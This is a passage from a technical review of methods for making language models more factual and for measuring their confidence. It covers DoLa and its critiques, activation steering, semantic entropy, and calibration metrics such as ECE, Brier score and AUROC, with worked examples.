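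DoLa relies on the assumption that a model's earlier layers mostly handle grammar and word patterns, and that factual knowledge enters in the later ones. To check this, Chuang and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B over sentences with labelled names and recorded which of its 32 layers gave the prediction most different from the final one. It was one of layers 22 to 30 for 58% of tokens in names, compared with 22% of other tokens. For those other tokens, it was usually the word embeddings at the bottom. Predictions of names therefore keep changing into the later layers, but the test doesn't show whether they become more accurate.

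DoLa searches only some of the model's layers. Chuang and colleagues split the layers into two to four ranges and used validation questions to choose one range per task. The last range worked best on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with short answers. They used the first range on every other task, which fits the assumption less well. They suggest that longer texts contain many ordinary words, for which a late layer is a poor reference. With either range, DoLa needs only one run of the model per token, so it made decoding only 1 to 8% slower.

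### The first results

TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects where people often repeat a myth. When asked how long to wait before reporting a missing person, LLaMA-33B answered 24 hours. With DoLa, it correctly answered that people can report it immediately. A version of GPT-3 trained as a judge marks whether each open-ended answer is truthful and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. The main score is the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative.

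DoLa raised this score for LLaMA-33B from 31.7 to 49.1. Over the same answers, truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4% and informativeness rose from 69.0% to 92.4%. These totals are enough to work out all four combinations:

| Answers by LLaMA-33B (%) | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 31.7 | 49.1 |
| True but uninformative | 30.8 | 7.3 |
| False but informative | 37.3 | 43.3 |
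| False and uninformative | 0.2 | 0.3 |

DoLa mainly made the model decline to answer less often. "I have no comment" fell from 38.1% of answers to 8.2%. Many of the new answers were right, but false answers also became more common. For instance, the model had declined to say what the effects of red shoes are, but with DoLa it answered that they make it harder to hide, which the judge marked as false.

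A combined score can therefore rise while a system gives its users more false answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Although truthfulness fell overall, the share of informative answers that were true rose from 46% to 53%. The two sets of informative answers cover different questions, however.

LLaMA-33B was the exception among the four sizes. Truthfulness rose from 30.4% to 42.1% for LLaMA-7B, from 38.8% to 48.8% for LLaMA-13B and from 50.2% to 54.3% for LLaMA-65B. The two smaller models rarely declined to answer without DoLa, so most of their gain must come from better answers. DoLa also raised the truthfulness of MPT-7B, a model from another developer, from 37.3% to 53.4%.

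The other main test was FACTOR, in which the model picks the one correct continuation of a paragraph out of four. DoLa improved all four LLaMA models on both the news and the Wikipedia questions, by between 0.2 and 3.7 points. A control supports the way DoLa chooses its early layer. When Chuang and colleagues picked that layer at random, the scores of the three larger models fell below those from ordinary decoding, with LLaMA-13B dropping from 61.1 to 53.8 on news. But the method needed a fairly large model. On GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, DoLa cut the news score from 41.0 to 22.2.

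### A scoring error and ten models

The largest gains were on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which scores each given answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, without having the model generate text. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which the single best answer has the highest total. MC2 is the total share of probability that goes to the correct answers. On LLaMA-7B, DoLa raised MC2 from 40.6 to 63.8.

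For this test alone, Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax and added up the raw log-ratios, because this gave higher scores. Their appendix reports both versions, with an MC2 score of 52.2 when softmax is included. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Steering off Course*. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token lowers an answer's total or leaves it unchanged. The raw log-ratios were all positive, so each extra token raised the total. At 2 points per token, a ten-token answer scores 20 and a five-token answer scores 10, regardless of their content. The correct answer in TruthfulQA is sometimes the longest option, and the faulty calculation then rewards it for its length.

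To show how much length alone could do, Da Silva and colleagues dropped the layer contrast altogether. They made all the final-layer logits positive, added 20 to each and left out the softmax. The MC2 scores were:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Length bias only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
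| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 62.6 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

An adjustment with no factual information did about as well as DoLa without softmax, or better, on five of these six models. With softmax, Llama 1 and Pythia still gained more than 11 points. The other eight of the ten models that Da Silva and colleagues tested gained almost nothing or got worse. They tried several layer ranges and values of α, and for seven of the ten models the best setting on TruthfulQA was α = 0, which switches off the plausibility constraint. (Their paper prints the constraint with the early layer's probability on the left-hand side, but this makes no difference at α = 0.) Even Llama 1's gain depended on switching the constraint off. Its MC1 score was 25.7 with ordinary decoding, 31.8 with DoLa at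 α = 0 and 25.5 at α = 0.1. The constraint can hurt on a multiple-choice test because the answers are fixed in advance, so excluding one token can drastically lower a correct answer's total score.

On FACTOR news, Llama 1 7B improved from 58% to 63%, much as in the original paper. Pythia fell from 51% to 48%, and the other eight models scored within about a point of their results with ordinary decoding.

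Da Silva and colleagues could not repeat the open-ended test because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 judge. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026), Li, You and colleagues later compared DoLa with their own method, including on other tasks in which the model writes its own answer. On Llama 3 8B, DoLa scored below ordinary decoding on all nine measures, including TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions (70.8 against 71.6), and CoQA, a set of conversations about a text (62.9 against 67.4). On Llama 2 7B, DoLa gained up to 2 points on the four factuality measures and lost up to 2 on the other five. Li and colleagues used default settings throughout, so a tuned DoLa might have done somewhat better.

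### Right and wrong answers rise together

To find the cause, Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers from layer to layer. Both probabilities usually stay near zero through most of the layers and then rise sharply at the same layer. In the Washington example, by contrast, "Seattle" is present from the start and only "Olympia" becomes more probable.

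The formula shows why this is a problem. For any two tokens A and B that pass the constraint, DoLa's score difference is:

score(A) − score(B) = log [ q_N(A) / q_N(B) ] − log [ q_M(A) / q_M(B) ]

The first term is the preference in ordinary decoding, and the second is the preference at the early layer. If A and B are about equally unlikely at the early layer, the second term is close to zero and DoLa leaves their order unchanged. DoLa can correct a mistake only when the wrong answer was already ahead at the early layer.

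This doesn't contradict the finding by Gupta and colleagues that the first token of a factual answer emerges relatively late. Facts may well emerge late, but plausible errors emerge just as late in these models, so lateness doesn't help distinguish the two.

It remains unclear why Llama 1 gains more than later models. Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural feature that separates the models that benefit from those that don't. They suspected the second stage of training, in which developers of many recent models use better data and a lower learning rate. But in OLMo, whose developers publish intermediate versions, the late joint rise was already present after 100 billion tokens of training, long before any second stage.

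### Repairing the reference prediction

The early layer may be a poor reference simply because its predictions can be almost uniform. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of DoLa's early predictions on 1,000 trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average was 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. The highest possible entropy for this model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is 11.76, which would mean every token had the same probability. On average, fewer than one of the early layer's top 25 tokens was also in the full model's top 25.

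Subtracting a flat prediction lowers every token's score by the same amount, which softmax cancels out. DoLa then only removes the implausible tokens. This would explain why DoLa and ordinary decoding have the same score for Llama 3 8B in the table above.

PruneCD gets its reference prediction by leaving out a few layers and running the rest of the model to the end. The last layers sharpen this prediction, so it still ranks sensible candidates, though it is worse than the full model's. Its entropy was 2.27, and on average 15.5 of its top 25 tokens matched the full model's. To choose the layers, Yu and colleagues removed one at a time and measured how far the MC1 score fell on TruthfulQA validation questions. They then left out the few whose removal lowered the score most.

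On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave these percentages:

| Method | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 88.9 | 42.0 | 37.3 |
| DoLa | 79.1 | 66.5 | 52.6 |
| PruneCD | 92.8 | 85.2 | 79.0 |

DoLa repeated the pattern seen on LLaMA-33B. The combined score rose by 15 points while the share of false answers nearly doubled, from 11% to 21%. The same happened on the 3-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. A nearly flat reference could hardly cause such a large change by itself. The layer range tuned for TruthfulQA may have given a less flat reference than the one on the trivia questions. The repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens the model has already used, may also have contributed. Chuang and colleagues added it to DoLa because the method tended to repeat sentences.

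PruneCD raised both components on the two larger models, but on the smallest one truthfulness fell from 73.4% to 66.5%. The gains on plain factual recall were far smaller. On the 8-billion-parameter model, exact-match scores rose from 67.0 to 67.5 on TriviaQA and from 37.0 to 37.6 on Natural Questions. If PruneCD were bringing out a lot of hidden knowledge, these scores should have risen more. Since Yu and colleagues used TruthfulQA to choose the layers, part of the larger gain on that benchmark may reflect its style of question. PruneCD's best result outside TruthfulQA was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 77.2% to 81.4%.

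SLED (Self Logits Evolution Decoding) addresses DoLa's dependence on a single early layer. According to Huang, it adjusts the final logits based on how the logits change across layers. One badly chosen layer then does less damage, but if the logits for right and wrong answers rise together, the change across layers does little to distinguish them.

Another possible flaw in DoLa is how it picks the layer. It compares predictions over the vocabulary, which doesn't show which parts of the prompt a layer draws on. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, kept the rest of DoLa but chose the layer using the model's attention weights. The three rules they tried pick the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, is most widely spread, or is most concentrated.

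Concentrated attention worked best on LLaMA-7B, where MC2 rose from 56.5 with DoLa to 62.8. The choice made little difference on newer models, where the best of the three rules beat DoLa by 0.5 points on Gemma-7B and 0.1 on Mistral-7B. In LLaMA-7B, both DoLa and the first of the attention rules mostly picked the earliest layer available, so their different signals often led to the same reference layer.

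Sakai and colleagues report that DoLa raised Mistral-7B's MC2 score on TruthfulQA from 48.0 to 56.3. They followed the original evaluation protocol, which leaves out the softmax on this benchmark, so the length bias may also affect their figures. With the corrected calculation, Da Silva and colleagues found almost no change, from 48.1 to 48.2.

### Contrast or constraint?

DoLa and most of its relatives combine a contrast with a plausibility constraint, so a gain could come from either. The constraint can improve text by itself when a program samples tokens at random. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.5, the second has 0.1, and thousands of unlikely tokens share the remaining 0.4. Plain sampling draws one of the unlikely tokens 40% of the time. With α = 0.1, the constraint removes all of them, and the top token's probability rises to 0.83. With α = 1, only the top token remains,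 which is greedy decoding.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects in vision-language models, which take an image as well as text. Contrastive methods for these models run the model a second time on a degraded input and subtract the result. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only its least informative parts. The models described 500 photographs, and the table gives the percentage of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the photograph. The cut-off was 0.1 wherever the constraint applied.

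| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding, which uses no contrast, did best on every model. Sampling with only the constraint beat VCD on all three models and SID on two. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's contrast on LLaVA with random noise of a similar size, the error rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. On LLaVA, VCD raised the scores of 66.5% of the absent objects that the model went on to mention, though it was supposed to lower them.

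The same explanation can't account for the main DoLa results on text. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding on TruthfulQA both with and without DoLa. The constraint never removes the top token, so it cannot change greedy output by itself. Either the contrast or the repetition penalty must have changed LLaMA's answers. A cleaner test would compare DoLa with greedy decoding that uses the same repetition penalty.

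The explanation may apply to another of their tests, in which GPT-4 compared answers to 80 chatbot questions and preferred DoLa's. They sampled those answers at a temperature of 0.7, and the constraint alone could have improved them.

Even for images, the contrast itself sometimes helps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, agree that switching the constraint on improves image descriptions whatever the contrast does. To measure the contrast separately, they asked models which of five objects was in a picture and recorded the adjustment before any filtering. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD's adjustment favoured the right object over the wrong ones in only 41.6% of cases, compared with 74.7% for SID, 93.6% for ICD, which subtracts a prediction made under a misleading instruction, and 98.3% for AvisC, which alters how the model represents the image. Only VCD lowered accuracy, from 71.1% without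 contrast to 69.2%. Accuracy rose to 77.5% with ICD, 81.5% with SID and 83.1% with AvisC. SID beat ICD, although its adjustment favoured the right object less often, because it corrected more than twice as many wrong answers.

The model also matters. On the 13-billion-parameter version of InstructBLIP, ICD's adjustment favoured the right object in only 5.6% of cases. A contrast can therefore carry useful information about a choice between a few named objects but do little to improve a long description. None of these experiments tested a contrast between layers in a text model, which needs its own controls.

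### Steering the hidden states

Activation steering acts before there are any token scores to adjust. The best-known version for truthfulness is Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), from 2023. Its developers first collect questions with answers labelled true or false and run the model on them. For each attention head they fit a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from the head's output whether the answer is true. They keep the heads whose probes do best and estimate, for each, the direction that leads from false answers to true ones. When the model later answers a new question, the program shifts the output of those heads at every token:

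head output ← head output + strength × direction

Unlike DoLa, ITI needs labelled examples. Chuang and colleagues list ITI's combined TruthfulQA score on LLaMA-7B as 43.5, compared with 26.9 for ordinary decoding and 40.8 for DoLa. With ITI, truthfulness alone rose from 30.4% to 49.1%. The MC1 score rose only from 25.6 to 25.9, so steering changed what the model wrote much more than how it ranked the answer choices. ITI's classifier was also trained on TruthfulQA, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of question.

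Huang points out that even a good probe shows only that a feature of the model's state correlates with truth, while steering relies on the assumption that changing this feature will make the output truer. The feature might instead track something that accompanies truth in the examples, such as a cautious tone. Steering would then make the model more cautious, which can count as truthful on TruthfulQA.

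The shift also applies to every token, including those unrelated to a factual claim. If it is too strong, the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, which raises its language-model loss (the average negative log-probability of the actual next token). Performance on other tasks can also drop. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, ITI lowered eight of the nine scores for Llama 3 8B. Most of the losses were under a point, but TriviaQA fell from 71.6 to 67.4. On Llama 2 7B, six of the nine scores rose, each by less than a point.

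Research has still moved towards this kind of method. Of the 116 works in Huang's review, 48 deal with internal states, and 29 of those date from 2026, though the review set out to emphasise steering. It is hard to predict whether a steering method will work on a new model. Da Silva and colleagues tested two other steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both are meant to replace worked examples in the prompt, such as pairs of countries and capitals, with a vector inserted into the model's hidden state.

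The first kind, function vectors, are made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads. With default settings, only 20% of the combinations of model and task reached 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples give. Searching over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised that share to 52%. For task vectors, which copy a whole hidden state, the share was 35%. The best layer for inserting the vector varied widely between models and between tasks, so developers who change models would have to repeat the search.

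## How is a model's confidence obtained, and how is its calibration measured?

Contrastive decoding and steering change which answer a model gives, but neither estimates how likely the answer is to be right. That takes a confidence score, and programs can compute one in several ways:

| Source of confidence | What the program does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability or perplexity | Combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities |
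| Top-two margin | Subtracts the second-highest token probability from the highest | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | Asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability of "True" | Token probabilities |
| Stated number or hedge | Reads the confidence that the model expresses in words | Text |
| Agreement among samples | Asks the question repeatedly and counts matching answers | Text |
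| Semantic entropy | Measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings | Text, with token probabilities optional |

The last column determines which sources outside developers can use. For example, OpenAI's interface returns no token probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, so developers can use only the sources that work from text. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors of unsupported output on 17 datasets. Access to a model's internals raised the best scores but did not guarantee an improvement, and the usefulness of stated confidence varied strongly between tasks and models.

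### Confidence from token probabilities

The most direct source is the probability that the model gave to its own answer:

P(answer | question) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each conditioned on the question and the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36. Long answers therefore tend to score low, so many programs average the log-probabilities instead. Exponentiating that average gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.71 here. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, 1.41, and a higher perplexity means lower confidence. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this averaging has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

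These figures measure how predictable the wording was, which depends only partly on the facts. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" give the same answer, but the model divides its probability among them, so each version can have a low probability even if the model would never name another city.

The margin is the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, and it shows whether the runner-up was almost as likely as the token chosen. Suppose the first token of a name has a probability of 0.40. If the runner-up has 0.38, the margin is 0.02, and a slightly different prompt might have produced another name. If the runner-up has 0.05, the margin is 0.35, and a small change to the prompt is less likely to alter the choice, although the top probability is the same. The margin has the same weakness as sequence probability, since the runner-up may only begin a different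 phrasing of the same answer.

P(True) avoids much of this problem by fixing the answer's wording before measuring confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and the answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to "True". The method worked better when the prompt also showed several other answers sampled from the model. But the model judges the answer using the same knowledge that produced it, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters and is now several generations old.

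### Confidence in words

A user can prompt the model to add a confidence score from 0 to 100 to its answer. This takes almost no extra computation, but the model generates the score as text, like the rest of the answer, and the method does not tie it to how often the model is right. Models also express doubt in hedges such as "probably" or "I think". These suit ordinary conversation better, but they must be converted to numbers before a program can use them as confidence scores.

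### Agreement and semantic entropy

Sampling several answers to the same question shows how much the answer depends on chance. If a model is asked about the museum's director ten times and answers "Berg" seven times, "Dahl" twice and "Lund" once, the agreement score for "Berg" is 0.7. Matching answers are easy to count when they are names or multiple-choice letters, but full sentences rarely match word for word.

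Farquhar and colleagues solve this by grouping answers by meaning. Their method has three steps:

1. The program samples several answers to the question, ten in their main experiments.
2. It clusters them by mutual entailment. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other. A second language model judges this. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches.
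3. It computes the entropy over the clusters.

The result is the semantic entropy:

SE = −Σₖ P(Cₖ) × ln P(Cₖ)

Here P(Cₖ) is the total probability of the sampled answers in cluster k, divided by the total for all the samples. When token probabilities aren't available, a discrete version uses the share of samples in each cluster. For the museum question the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten, if all ten differed.

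For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into factual claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers. They tried this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. The discrete version of their method separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

The clustering can, however, separate correct answers that differ only in detail. Asked when a television company launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the exact date and sometimes only the year. The entailment check put these answers in different clusters because the year does not imply the date, so the method reported uncertainty about a correct answer. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested standard entailment models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers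 that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". The models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same answer.

Long answers cause a related problem, since almost any two of them differ in some detail. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and the number of clusters on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. When every sample forms its own cluster, the discrete version gives the same value for every such question, however similar the answers are. Nguyen and colleagues replace the clusters with a graded similarity between each pair of answers, so two answers that differ slightly add less uncertainty than two that contradict each other.

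### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level. For example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Three metrics are common, and each measures something different.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The program sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

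ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, considers every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. It is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half:

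AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score. For AUROC, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 20 of those are right.

- **ECE:** The accuracy is 0.8 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, so both gaps are 0.1. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10.
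- **Brier score:** (48 × 0.1² + 12 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.206.
- **AUROC:** With 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones, there are 2,176 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 × 20 = 960 of them, and 48 × 12 + 20 × 20 = 976 are ties. The AUROC is (960 + 488) / 2,176, or about 0.67.

Now keep the same 100 answers and change only the confidence:

| Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
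|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.10 | 0.206 | 0.67 |
| 0.68 for every answer | 0 | 0.218 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 for the same two groups | 0 | 0.196 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 for every right answer, 0.5 for every wrong one | 0.43 | 0.189 | 1.00 |

The model in the second row always reports its average accuracy as its confidence. Its ECE is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The scores in the last row are poorly calibrated, since they understate how often the first group of answers is right and badly overstate how often the second is, but a threshold of 0.55 would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

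The Brier score reflects both properties, so a poor score doesn't show which one is responsible. Of the 0.206 in the first row, 0.01 comes from the calibration gaps and disappears in the third row. The remaining 0.196 comes from having right and wrong answers in the same group, and adjusting the two confidence values can't remove it. Papers that report ECE should therefore also report AUROC.

### Reliability diagrams and the choice of bins

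A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, one point has a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other has a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.5. Both lie below the diagonal, which means the model is overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a large gap may involve only a few answers.

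The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.65 and gets 40 right, then gives another 50 with a confidence of 0.75 and gets 30 right. With ten bins of equal width, the two groups fall into different bins, each with a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.15. With five bins, both groups fall into the bin from 0.6 to 0.8. Their average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.70, so the errors cancel and the ECE is 0.

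Using more bins reveals more such errors but leaves fewer answers in each bin. If ten answers each have exactly an 80% chance of being right, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average, so a perfectly calibrated model can appear to have an ECE of 0.10. With 1,000 answers in the bin, the average difference is 0.01. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, and Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, so their ECE figures would not be strictly comparable even if the models and tasks were the same.

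### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

If a score ranks answers well but has the wrong scale, a developer can correct it afterwards using a calibration set, a separate collection of questions with known answers. Temperature scaling uses the same temperature T that controls random sampling. For a single confidence c, it divides the log-odds by T and converts the result back into a probability:

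c′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−L / T)), where L = ln[c / (1 − c)]

The developer chooses the T that gives the observed outcomes the highest average log-probability. In the worked example, T is about 1.64, which changes a confidence of 0.9 to 0.79 and one of 0.6 to 0.56. The ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.03. The AUROC stays at 0.67 because each answer has a single score, and dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

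That guarantee doesn't cover a confidence taken from several answer options. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within a question, so the model's answer stays the same. The ranking of different questions by confidence can change. Suppose the options for one question have probabilities of 0.80, 0.20, 0 and 0, and those for another have 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The second question has the more confident answer before scaling, but at T = 2 the top probabilities become 0.67 and 0.58, so the first does. Such changes in ranking can raise or lower the AUROC.

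If the calibration set is small, the model may happen to answer every question in it correctly. The fitted temperature T then goes to zero, and every later answer gets a confidence of 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at or above 1, so that the correction can never make the model more confident.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that assigns a probability to each range of scores. It chooses the steps that minimise the squared error on the calibration set, provided that a higher score never gets a lower probability. In the worked example, it maps 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.5, which gives an ECE of 0 on those answers. It also works on scores that are not probabilities, such as semantic entropy with its sign reversed. If answers with a score of 0.7 were right 60% of the time and an equal number with 0.8 were right 50% of the time, it would map both scores to 0.55. Such ties can change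 the AUROC slightly. Isotonic regression also needs more data than temperature scaling because it fits many steps rather than one number.

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular after finding that it was often the best correction for image and document classifiers. Those classifiers were overconfident partly because, even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's probabilities towards 1. During one stage of training, a network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities became less accurate.

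Language models seem to lose calibration after their initial training on text. Mattei and Loureiro cite Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), who found that models are fairly well calibrated at that point, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both damage calibration. Kadavath and colleagues had seen this effect of reinforcement learning in 2022. Their models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated on several multiple-choice tests, but a simple temperature adjustment corrected most of the miscalibration.

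A correction holds only for questions like those in the calibration set. If the model is much less accurate on a new subject or in another language, the same confidence corresponds to lower accuracy.

### Which scores separate right answers from wrong ones?

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with earlier methods on five English question sets, using six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, had 0.691, so most of semantic entropy's advantage over it must come from clustering answers by meaning.

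Better clustering appears to help further. Hoche and colleagues trained a small model to recognise whether two answers to a question state the same fact, using answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to other questions. They tested it in four existing methods on 18 combinations of models and datasets, some of which included images. The best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest method using its usual way of comparing answers.

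Repeated sampling is expensive for reasoning models, because every sample includes a long chain of reasoning. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested how many samples are worth drawing. They used three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 English tasks, most of them multiple-choice. For stated confidence they averaged the numbers attached to the majority answer. The combined score is the plain average of stated confidence and agreement. The table gives the AUROC:

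| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The combined score with only two samples beat either score alone with eight. One likely reason is that agreement between two samples can only be 1 or 0.5, which leaves many ties for the stated confidence to break. Six more samples added 0.04 in mathematics and about 0.02 elsewhere.

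Agreement scored lower than stated confidence in all three averages, but not in every task. In law, with eight samples, agreement had an AUROC of 0.668 and stated confidence had 0.594. Agreement also scored higher on competition mathematics, at 0.900 against 0.817, though that task had only 60 problems. Del and colleagues measured only AUROC because they considered neither score's scale dependable. Their results show that stated confidence is useful for ranking answers, but not whether these models are right 90% of the time when they report 90% confidence.

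### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement detects an error only if the model gives different answers when asked again. If the model's training data contained the museum's old newsletter and nothing newer, it may answer "Berg" ten times out of ten. The agreement is then 1 and the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a fact the model has learned correctly. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and is not meant for consistent errors like this one.

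Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the repeated errors separately. They counted an error as repeated if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong first answer. They then tested each confidence score on two sets of answers, one in which all the errors were repeated and one in which they varied. The table shows the range of AUROC over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two English datasets, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ:

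| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on this model and a second one | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The collapse of semantic entropy is partly a result of the test's design. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the samples agreed, so the score could hardly distinguish them from correct answers. The declines in the other scores are more informative because those scores don't measure agreement. Even the probe was worse at distinguishing repeated errors from correct answers.

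Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors were much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors were about as frequent or slightly more frequent. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors that larger models still make. The exact share depends on how answers are sampled. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes repetition more likely than the temperature of 1 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests.

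A second model helps detect errors because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. Letting the second model read the answer and training a probe on its hidden states too improved detection for all four models.

### What hedges are worth

A model's "probably" would be informative if the model used it consistently, even if it didn't mean what a person's does. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and taking the share that did not contradict it. They then assigned each hedge the average confidence of the sentences containing it.

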